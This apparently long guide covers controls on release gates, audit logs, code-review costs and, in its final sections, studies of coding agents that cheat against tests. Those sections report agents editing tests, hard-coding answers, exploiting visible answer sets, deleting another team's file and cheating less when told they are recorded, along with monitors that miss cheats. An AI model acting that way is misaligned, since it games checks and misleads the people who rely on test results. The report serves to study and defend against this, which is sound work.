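Somebody also has to notice if log entries stop being copied. An hour without entries may mean that nobody changed a gate, or that an administrator turned off logging before changing one. NIST requires an alert when logging fails. A company can also have the platform write a routine entry every few minutes, so that any longer gap is suspicious. It can block releases until the log is working again.

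### False entries and unread logs

Cryptography protects an entry only after it is in the log. If an engineer lowers the threshold to meet a deadline and gives the reason as "outdated test cases", a Merkle tree will preserve that false reason. Crosby and Wallach accept this limit. They assume that whoever submits an event behaves correctly at that moment, and note that a malicious client could insert garbage.

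A log written by the party it describes is weak evidence. This problem also arose with falsified transcripts of AI agents' work at OpenAI in July 2026. The platform should therefore generate as much of each entry as possible, including the old value, the new value, the account and the time. The reason has to come from the requester, so a reviewer should check it against evidence such as the scores of earlier releases.

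An accurate log is useful only if someone reads it. Likewise, an auditor must request a cryptographic proof to find out whether it fails. NIST requires organisations to review their logs but lets them choose how often and what to look for.

The more entries a log has, the harder it is to find an improper change by reading a sample. Suppose a pipeline writes 20,000 entries a day, and one of them this month is an improper threshold change. A reviewer who reads 200 random entries each day has a 1% chance of finding it. Random checks are better at detecting repeated improper changes. A reviewer who checks a random 10% of entries has a 90% chance of missing a single bad change, but only about a 4% chance of missing all of 30. Since one bad change may be enough for a gate to release a harmful model, sampling is a poor way to protect it.

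Reviewing gate changes works better when they are picked out by type and each one is sent to somebody who can act on it. On GitHub, that would include every ruleset edit, override and change to the default branch. Administrators can also filter GitHub's record of rule checks to show only bypasses, and can see who approved each pull request and the results of the required checks. An entry in that list doesn't prove bad intent. At one time, administrators who edited files on GitHub's website could bypass branch protections without being told they were doing so.

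An auditor who requests a filtered list from a very large log may also need proof that the server left nothing out. Crosby and Wallach solve this by marking important events and every branch above them in the Merkle tree. The server can then skip the unmarked branches and still prove that the list is complete. The mark could also be a number, with each branch carrying the highest value beneath it. If the number were the size of a threshold cut, an auditor could request every cut of more than one percentage point. The platform should set these marks itself, because someone who wants to hide a change won't mark it as important.

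Automated monitors can help read the audit logs, but a person still has to decide whether a change was justified. The evaluation team in the 500-case example might receive three or four alerts about gate changes a month, few enough to read each one properly. If the team also gets alerts for every failed test and routine update, it will soon start dismissing them unread.

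## What the controls cost ordinary development

Suppose an engineer notices that one case in the 500-case gate still expects last month's price. Correcting it takes ten minutes, but the evaluation team owns the file, so the engineer has to open a pull request, explain the mistake and wait for someone on that team to approve it. Delays like this are the usual argument against strict control of gates, though they are not the only drawback.

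### Where the time goes

Somebody has to review each change. At a mid-sized German software company, developers on three projects spent 5.2 to 10 hours a week on code review, or 13% to 25% of their time, according to *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021). The same paper cites 3.2 hours a week at Google. At Google's rate, a company with 60 developers would spend 192 hours a week on review, nearly five full-time jobs.

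Teams would do most of this review work without any gate, because they review code for other reasons too. DX's *What are code reviews even for* cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects. Developers also used reviews to discuss alternatives and keep up with each other's work. A control that relies on a review the team already does therefore adds little work, while requiring a second approver from another team adds more.

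Review also interrupts people. The reviewer stops other work to read the change, and the author later has to leave a new task to respond to comments. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) lists task switching among the main difficulties developers report.

Some of the damage never appears in review statistics, because nobody opens a pull request. Suppose a company changes its prices, which makes ten of the 500 expected answers wrong. A model that used to pass 480 cases, or 96%, now gives the new prices, fails those ten and scores 94%, so the gate blocks a good model. If every correction takes a week to approve, engineers may leave the stale cases alone and ask for an exception at release time. (Hiding the tests has a separate cost, since coding agents can do worse at tasks when they can't see what the tests require.)

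Slow approval also encourages workarounds, such as bundling several changes into a single pull request to wait only once, or calling a change urgent. The FCA's *Implementing technology change*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, covers more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of the total, but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA plausibly links heavy use of emergency changes to old technology. But firms also shorten some of their checks for emergencies, so slow normal approvals would give staff another reason to use the label.

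### DORA's research on outside approval

The best-known evidence on approval comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. It measures the speed of software delivery and its stability, which includes how often changes fail.

*Accelerate*, a 2018 book from the same research, examined approval by someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board (a committee that approves changes before release). Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

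DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) separately tested a light, clearly understood change process and a formal one in which an outside board or senior manager had to approve significant changes. Respondents with the formal process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, while those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data did support the hypothesis that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, and that larger batches fail more. The report's total of more than 31,000 professionals covers six years of the programme's research.

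DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still accepts separation of duties. It recommends that a colleague approve each change during code review, that automated tests catch problems early, and that high-risk changes get extra scrutiny. It warns that sending every change through the same process leaves people too little attention for the changes that need it.

Surveys like these show which practices occur together, but they can't easily show cause. A company may have created an approval board because its releases kept failing. Old, tangled software could cause both slow delivery and heavy approval. DORA's measure of performance also includes speed, so a process that makes people wait will push a team towards the lowest group even if the waiting does some good.

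The result about failed changes has a similar weakness. Suppose a bank's changes would fail 20% of the time without outside approval and 10% with it, while a web shop's simpler software has a 10% failure rate without outside approval. Both companies would report the same failure rate in a survey, so the bank's process would look useless even though it halves the failures. The 2.6 figure is also hard to update, because DORA has replaced its groups of low to elite performers with "archetypes", according to the analyst firm RedMonk.

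The FCA's review has the advantage of using records of actual changes. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Boards could still be useful despite these figures, because major changes are harder and people may hold back a weak proposal if they know a board will read it. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old also had proportionally fewer incidents, which is some evidence for formal control. But a board that never rejects a change probably adds more delay than safety.

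DORA asked about outside approval of significant changes in general. An evaluation team that approves only changes to the gate may see a few requests a month, so the 2.6 figure is little evidence of how much its approvals hinder development. But the figure is a good reason not to send every code change to that team.

### Measured delays

According to Meta (2022), its median code review took a few hours in early 2021, but the slowest quarter could take as much as a day. Employees whose slowest reviews took longer were less satisfied. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer have since risen 51% in a year, with coding agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

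*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

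The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Among pull requests that did get a comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall delays fell again only because more pull requests were merged without a written human comment.

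The company didn't revert a larger share of its changes, so quality didn't obviously collapse. But reverts are a poor test of whether anyone weakened a gate, and the evidence comes from a single company with no limits on its AI tool budget.

A study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton covers many more companies. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days after companies adopted coding agents. Some of the added time went to rework, since the share of pull requests in which reviewers required changes nearly doubled, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Companies produced 30% more code without a statistically significant increase in finished software. An updated version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms (Woodruff,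 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*).

The evidence on delays to agents' changes seems mixed. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of creation, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster than people's in every month studied. But ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that in a study of 253 organisations by the software analytics company LinearB, agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes.

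The most likely explanation is that agents' changes merge quickly where nobody has to read them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes got no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The paper suggests that projects review what they think is risky. If so, they are underestimating the risk of test changes. Tests look harmless because they don't run in the product, but they can decide whether a release gate passes.

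### Why waits grow so quickly

Delay rises much faster than workload as a team approaches the limit of what it can review. The simplest queue shows why. Changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day. The team can review an average of μ a day, one at a time, and review times vary at random. Let ρ = λ/μ be the share of the team's capacity in use. The average number of changes waiting or under review is then ρ/(1 − ρ). That number also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each change spends in the system, so:

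average time = ρ/(1 − ρ) ÷ λ = 1/(μ − λ)

For a team that can review ten changes a day:

| Arrivals per day | Capacity in use | Average number waiting or under review | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 days |

A busy day's backlog carries over, but a team can't save unused review time from a quiet day. A team that can review ten requests a day and receives eight can clear a backlog of five in two and a half days. If it receives an average of 9.5, clearing the same backlog takes ten days, and another busy day will probably come before then.

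If agents raise the number of changes from 8 to 9.5 a day, an increase of only 19%, the average time quadruples. A larger increase can exceed what the team can review. With the same growth as He and colleagues' company, this team would receive 24.8 changes a day and could review 15. The backlog would then grow by about ten changes a day for as long as reviewers kept up their old standard. The company avoided this by lowering the standard and handing work to automated reviewers.

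A small specialist team can also take much longer to respond than general reviewers who are equally busy. Suppose the evaluation team can handle one gate change a day and receives an average of four requests per five-day week. It is busy 80% of the time, like the general reviewers who receive eight changes a day, but its average response takes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 days instead of half a day. Because the team is free a fifth of the time, a manager might reasonably overlook this delay.

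The formula is only a guide, because tired reviewers skim, urgent changes jump the queue, and an agent that opens ten pull requests at once causes longer waits than ten arriving at random times would.

Survey evidence that AI reviewers shorten the review queue is weak, though they ought to add capacity. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a survey of 2,590 developers at a large company. Developers thought AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't. Overloaded developers may be the keenest to try it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in a LeadDev survey called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. A company that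 sells AI code review sponsored that survey.

DORA's recent work is consistent with this. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and concluded that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarises the result as higher throughput, often with some loss of stability. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI investment warns that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code faster.

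### GitHub's option to skip a wait

By default, when GitHub Copilot's coding agent opens a pull request or pushes new work to one, the project's automated workflows, including its tests, don't run until a person approves them. GitHub explains in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* that this protects projects, because a workflow may have access to secrets or repository permissions, but also slows feedback on whether Copilot's work passes the tests. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to let the workflows run immediately.

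Approval delays matter because agents work by trial and error. Suppose Copilot needs five test runs to get a change right, each run takes ten minutes, and a person takes two hours to notice each approval request. Approval then adds ten hours of waiting to 50 minutes of testing. The person also has to interrupt other work five times to approve the runs.

Skipping this approval removes a chance to look at Copilot's code before it runs, though the change must still pass any required checks and reviews before it is merged. If Copilot has edited the workflow file, the edited version could run with the project's secrets before anyone has seen it. The option seems sensible for a repository whose test workflows hold no valuable secrets and whose release gate is defined elsewhere. For a repository that can deploy to customers, the old wait for approval is probably worth keeping.

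### Rare disasters and everyday delay

The best argument for strict control is that a few failures can cost more than years of approval delays. Suppose a company handles 100 gate changes a year, and independent approval costs $300 per change in time and delay, or $30,000 in total. If approval cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million loss from 1% to 0.5%, it saves an average of $100,000 a year, well above its cost. If it cuts the chance only to 0.9%, it saves an average of $20,000, which is less than it costs.

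Nobody can measure that difference at one company. At 1% a year, a loss of this size happens about once a century, so ordinary failure rates provide almost no information about it. This weakens DORA's evidence against strict gates, but supporters of strict gates have little evidence either. The FCA's figures do suggest that severity deserves attention. Changes caused 7.4% of customer-facing incidents in 2019, but 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity.

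Laws or industry standards also require some companies to have someone other than the author approve a change. DORA argues that ordinary code review can meet this requirement if the platform records who wrote and who approved each change. That is right for a rule that requires only a second person, but the payment card standard requires management approval after a manual review, and a colleague can't give that.

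The case for peer review with automated checks is that colleagues know the code, tests run in minutes, and small changes are easier to understand and undo. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* reports a survey of financial firms in which those requiring one approval had a median delivery score three times as high as those requiring six. Firms that used cross-department committees performed worst. Firms that included the team's own manager in the approval chain performed better, apparently because other departments answer managers faster. Fleming works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, and the score measures delivery rather than safety.

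The case for peer review is stronger for most code than for changes to the release gate, because a bad code change will often fail a test or cause a visible fault that the team can reverse. Tests can't reliably show that weakening them was a mistake, so a person without a stake in the release has to judge changes to the gate.

### Cheaper ways to keep control

Controlling only the files and settings that decide the gate's result saves the most time. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a week, three of which affect the gate, and each additional approval takes half an hour. Requiring approval for only those three takes an hour and a half a week, compared with 50 hours for all 100. The company has to list the right files, including any script that reads the threshold, but the list is short enough to check regularly.

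Path-based approval rules can also determine which changes need no human reviewer. Adams and colleagues describe Meta's RADAR system, which approves some changes automatically. A model scores each change's risk of causing an incident. Changes from automated tools generally must be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the tool has a good record, while people's changes must be among the safest 5% by default. An AI reviewer then reads the code. RADAR excludes code covered by US financial-reporting law and, for people's changes, files on blocklists. It also excludes AI coding tasks with words such as "test" in their names, to prevent automated changes to test infrastructure without human oversight.

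By the time of the paper, RADAR had merged 331,720 of the 535,290 changes it had reviewed. RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. These comparisons favor RADAR because it handles the changes that looked safest to begin with. Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible as written. DX interprets this as 3.3 times faster, or a cut of about 70%.

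RADAR's rules would need adjusting for a release gate that requires a certain percentage of tests to pass. Its AI reviewer treats added tests as a sign of safety, but adding easy tests can lift a blocked model over the threshold. A risk score trained on past incidents may also rate a threshold change as safe, because few incident reports will list a threshold as the cause. Path rules should therefore apply first, and risk scores only to changes the path rules don't cover.

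Companies can also match the strictness of a gate to the harm a bad release could do. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels at Meta: no gate, a weekend gate, and gates for changes with a medium or high impact on users. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, blocks every change during a deployment freeze. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tested a model that could let the safer changes through. On unseen data from 2024, about 93% of the changes it flagged were risky, but it missed about 21% of the risky ones. That miss rate might be acceptable on an ordinary day, but much less so during a live match.

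Reviewers already give riskier changes some extra scrutiny without a rule. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports a median review time of 5.13 hours for security-related changes by Claude Code, compared with 1.71 hours for its other changes. A written policy would make this more consistent. For an internal tool, one colleague could approve a change to the gate. For the 500-case gate, it might be reasonable to require approval from two members of the evaluation team. A gate on downloadable model weights could also require approval from a senior person who gains nothing from the release.

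Some delays happen because people forget, and these are easy to fix. *Nudge* (2020) describes a Microsoft service that finds overdue pull requests, works out whether the author or a reviewer is holding them up, and sends that person a reminder. Over 18 months it covered more than 8,500 pull requests in 147 repositories, and completion times fell by over 60% on average. Reminders leave the approval rule unchanged, but they won't help much if reviewers are already working at 95% of capacity.

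Stale tests need a different remedy, because an engineer who finds a wrong price in a test shouldn't have to wait a week to correct it. The company can let developers correct a working copy of the 500 cases and test against it immediately, while the release gate keeps using the approved copy. The evaluation team then reviews the corrections in a batch before the next release, which interrupts the team less than reviewing each one as it arrives.

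## AI agents that optimise against the tests they are given

A person who weakens a gate usually has a motive, such as meeting a deadline. A coding agent may weaken one only because somebody told it to make the tests pass. The engineer who gives that instruction wants working software and assumes that the tests will pass because the software works, but an agent can follow the instruction exactly and still leave the software broken.

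### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, applies the law to coding agents. Tests can only approximate what a user wants, and an agent under pressure to pass them will tend to find the places where the two differ. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

The pass rate in the 500-case gate is a fair guide to quality while developers are trying to improve the model in general. But if someone tells an agent to raise the rate from 94% to 95%, the agent needs five more passes, and the gate counts them the same however the agent gets them.

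Training can strengthen an agent's tendency to optimise against its tests. Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that earns a reward is strengthened. In coding tasks, the model often earns the reward by passing a test. NIST warns that developers have to design these tasks carefully, because models can otherwise settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

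A simplified calculation shows how quickly that can happen. Let a be the share of attempts that use a shortcut, s the shortcut's pass rate, and g the pass rate of genuine attempts. If each round of training copies the mix of attempts that passed in the round before, then:

next a = a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × g)

Suppose the tasks are hard, so genuine attempts pass 5% of the time, while a shortcut passes 90% of the time. If 1% of attempts use the shortcut at first, the share rises to 15% after one round of training, 77% after two and 98% after three. Real training moves in smaller steps, but the shortcut still spreads whenever it passes more often than genuine attempts do. An access control that lowers the shortcut's pass rate below that of genuine attempts makes the shortcut die out.

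### Three ways to pass without doing the task

Agents' shortcuts fall into three broad groups, and a control that stops one may do nothing about another.

| Behaviour | In the 500-case gate | Read-only tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering tests | The agent changes the expected answers in failing cases | Stop it | Stop it, if the agent also can't write to them |
| Altering the test environment | The agent changes the software that runs the cases or reports the result | Stop it only if the protection covers that software | The same |
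| Fitting code to visible tests | The agent supplies the right answers to particular cases and leaves the model as weak as before | Don't stop it | Mostly stop it |

Fitting code to visible tests is hard to prevent with access controls, because the agent edits only the files it is supposed to edit.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Cheating is hard to count because someone has to decide whether each pass was genuine. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this judgement by using tests that contradict the written specification. A correct solution fails these tests, so any pass is cheating, and an agent's cheating rate is the share of these tasks it passes.

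Zhong and colleagues started from two existing sets of tasks. LiveCodeBench contains short programming problems, and SWE-bench contains real faults in large open-source projects. An AI model altered the tests in one of two ways. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong. For example, a function whose correct answer is 2 has to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the correct and the incorrect answer for the same input. Each version has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues also ran the known correct fix against the altered tests and discarded any task where the fix still passed.

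Agents could read and edit the tests and had several chances to submit. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a test that was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on impossible versions of SWE-bench tasks when the original tasks were easier. They suggest that an agent has to understand a complicated project before it can find a shortcut.

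The wording of the instructions mattered a lot on short problems. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, though o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting tasks under a loose prompt and 54% under the strict one. Most real software looks more like SWE-bench, so strict instructions are worth adding to the prompt but don't replace restrictions on the agent's permissions.

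Newer models have since replaced the GPT-5, o3 and Claude models tested in this experiment, so its percentages shouldn't be read as describing current agents. The experiment is still unusually useful for access control because it varied what the agents could see and edit while keeping the tasks the same.

### Hidden tests and read-only tests, compared

Zhong and colleagues compared three arrangements on SWE-bench: tests the agent could read and edit, tests it could read but not edit, and tests it couldn't see.

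Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only tests restored that performance and stopped agents from passing by editing tests. The scoring program enforced this by putting back the original tests, which is the clean-copy form of read-only protection. Read-only access worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not prevent other kinds of cheating, and OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. A company that finds read-only tests sufficient for one agent should therefore check again when it switches to another.

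Near-zero cheating on tasks with hidden tests is close to guaranteed, because an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. The result shows that hidden tests protect a gate well, but not that the agents had become more honest, since an agent that tried to cheat and failed would count as not cheating.

Hidden tests also protect less when they resemble the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, in folders where the agents could edit everything, including the tests. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, running models from 2025. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

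Hidden test cases can make honest solutions look like cheating and can fail to catch incomplete ones. On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine solutions passed every visible case but failed a hidden one, and four of those were honest attempts that had missed a single case. Three incomplete solutions by Claude Code passed all the hidden cases because the problem's test cases didn't cover enough of the possible inputs. A hidden set for a release gate should therefore contain different kinds of cases from the visible set, which takes more work than setting aside a random share.

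### A way to stop, and more chances to try

An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. In the main ImpossibleBench set-up, it could explain that a test was wrong, but the run continued and kept reporting failures. Zhong and colleagues also tried letting agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run at once. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had little effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Adding it reduced performance on the original tasks relatively little.

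For the two OpenAI models, that is a bigger improvement than strict wording produced on the same kind of task, and it needs no change in permissions. But an option to call a person only helps if the agent notices the problem and acts on it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for help when they should, Claude often recognised that it couldn't complete a task but submitted an answer anyway, while GPT-5.4 tended to pursue the wrong goal with high confidence.

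In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across all models on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues think agents become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed.

Repeated failure doesn't explain why some newer models cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) examined 55 cheats by Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. In 16 of them, the agent wrote the shortcut into its first version of the code, before running any tests. The number of consecutive failures beforehand didn't help predict which agents would cheat. Limiting the number of attempts would do little to stop agents like these, which had read the tests and seen the contradiction.

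### How often newer agents cheat

On those tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 cases (22%), compared with 3% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 2% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. In every case of cheating, the agent wrote code to fit the incorrect test. The set-up allowed agents to edit the tests, but none left an edited test behind, so making the tests read-only would not have prevented any of the 55 cheats.

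*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports results from 20 impossible coding tasks, run under several levels of pressure. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 episodes, although it had never chosen the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. A model's stated intentions are therefore poor evidence of what it will do.

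The same Sonnet model had a cheating rate of 22% in one careful experiment and zero in another. The tasks and instructions differed, and Ghosh shows how much instructions can matter. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks. It cheated on 8 when the prompt also included a note that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, on 6 when it included "This session is recorded", and on one when it included an instruction not to write special cases for the tests. Honest performance didn't change. A cheating rate therefore describes an agent under particular instructions on particular tasks, so a company should be wary of applying a published rate to its own pipeline.

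Pressure from the user also affects whether agents exploit their tests. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 34 machine-learning tasks. Each task had a public set of examples, whose correct answers were in the agent's workspace, and a private set that the agent couldn't see. After each round, the user reported the public score and asked for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. In 403 of 1,326 runs (30%), the agent used the public answers to raise its score.

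The gap between the scores can be large. In ten preliminary runs on a simpler task, every agent reached 100% on the public set, while accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%. A gate that read the public score would have passed all ten. More insistent users brought the first exploit forward from about round 20 to round 4, on average, whereas an explicit ban cut the share of runs with an exploit from 100% to 8.3%. Chen and colleagues also found that more capable agents exploited the answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.)

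The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but there is a clear gap between the best and worst models.

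Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tricks for passing tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. Cheating rates vary with the definition used. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11%, still the lowest on that benchmark, and xAI's Grok a rate of 78%.

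Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, if agents meet 100 such opportunities a day and each is independent, there is a 55% chance of at least one cheat on any given day. Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios that researchers built to contain them, but a large company also runs far more than 100 tasks a day.

### Detection by monitors

A second model can read the agent's work to look for cheating that access controls don't prevent. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors, which detected 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% and Opus 4 57% to 65%. Agents gave plausible excuses for some of the missed cheats. One agent wrote code that contradicted its task but matched the faulty test, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this kept the software compatible with older versions.

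Suppose that 1,000 changes pass the tests and 50 of them are cheats. A monitor that catches 60% of the cheats misses 20. That may be tolerable for ordinary code, but less so if one of the 20 affects what a later gate measures.

Newer monitors look better, at least on short problems. In Ghosh's experiment, a Sonnet 5.5 judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, while fixed rules applied to the record of the agent's actions caught 27 cheats. The judge did as well when it read only the agent's final report, because every agent that had cheated disclosed it when asked for a report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 cheats. Asking for a report takes almost no effort, so a pipeline might as well do it, but agents won't always be so open. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of its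 103 cheating episodes.

Simple checks for edited test files can flag correct solutions as cheating. Gabor and colleagues found that Gemini CLI deleted the test script in six runs, but its solution was correct each time. They think it had learned in training to clean up files when it finished.

A monitor's count of cheating also tends to be too low, because it leaves out the cheats the monitor misses. For this reason, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the rates from its own monitor as lower bounds.

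### Training with weak and strict tests

Access controls are just as important during training, when an agent learns which behaviour earns a reward. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small open models on 1,461 hard programming tasks. The reward came from a weak evaluator, which ran the tests alongside the agent's own files, so a submission could interfere with its own test. They also scored the same work with a strict evaluator, which ran the solution separately and compared its answers with the right ones, but this score never affected the reward.

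In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the weak evaluator's flaws. Pass rates on the weak evaluator rose during training, while pass rates on the strict one stayed near zero. Forbidding the models to use the flaws delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. In another version, the models had read about the flaws only in earlier training documents, not in the instructions, and the gap between the two pass rates still widened. Anyone watching only the weak evaluator's pass rate would have thought the models were learning to program.

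The cheating also spread to agents without this training. After seeing ten passing submissions from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed cheats in 85% of its own submissions, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received feedback from the weak evaluator, it cheated in 25% of those episodes. This supports the view that failure can encourage cheating, whether or not it did so for the Claude 5.5 models in *Truthgate*.

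The Qwen team tried to correct the reward instead. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that read the full record of each training attempt and penalised shortcuts, such as looking up an existing solution. The team added new patterns to the monitor as the model found new shortcuts. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
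|---|---|---|
| Passed with a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained with the monitor did 50% more genuine work, but its total pass rate was lower. A gate based only on the total pass rate would have selected the worse model. However, the same monitor both penalised and counted the shortcuts, so any it missed would appear in the table as genuine work.

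The Qwen team also has some evidence on access limits. Before this experiment, it had closed several known leaks in its training environments. Overall, 60% of attempts then passed, compared with 47% of those that tampered with tests and 41% of those that tampered with the software running the tests. By the condition in the earlier calculation, training should no longer have favoured either kind of tampering, but attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time. This pattern is what one would expect if the limits were working, although agents may tamper mostly on tasks that they are already failing, which would also lower the pass rates for tampering.

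### What the limits cost agents

Hiding tests from agents or human developers withholds information they could use honestly, as in the FrogNano task that left an interval's end points unspecified.

Faulty tests are a worse problem when the agent can't correct them. Nine of the 154 problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that were wrong or that accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers to particular test cases on four of those nine problems and one of the other 145, Claude Code on three and three, and Gemini CLI on two and none. The sample is small, but the difference is large and suggests that correcting tests is a way to prevent cheating.

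Faulty tests are common enough to matter. One of the supposedly sound control tasks in Ghosh's experiment had a test that contradicted the task's description. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples of tests that check something unrelated to the task, or that require a spelling mistake in the output. Tasks that the Qwen team's model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. If an agent keeps failing the same task, somebody should read the test before concluding that the agent is weak.

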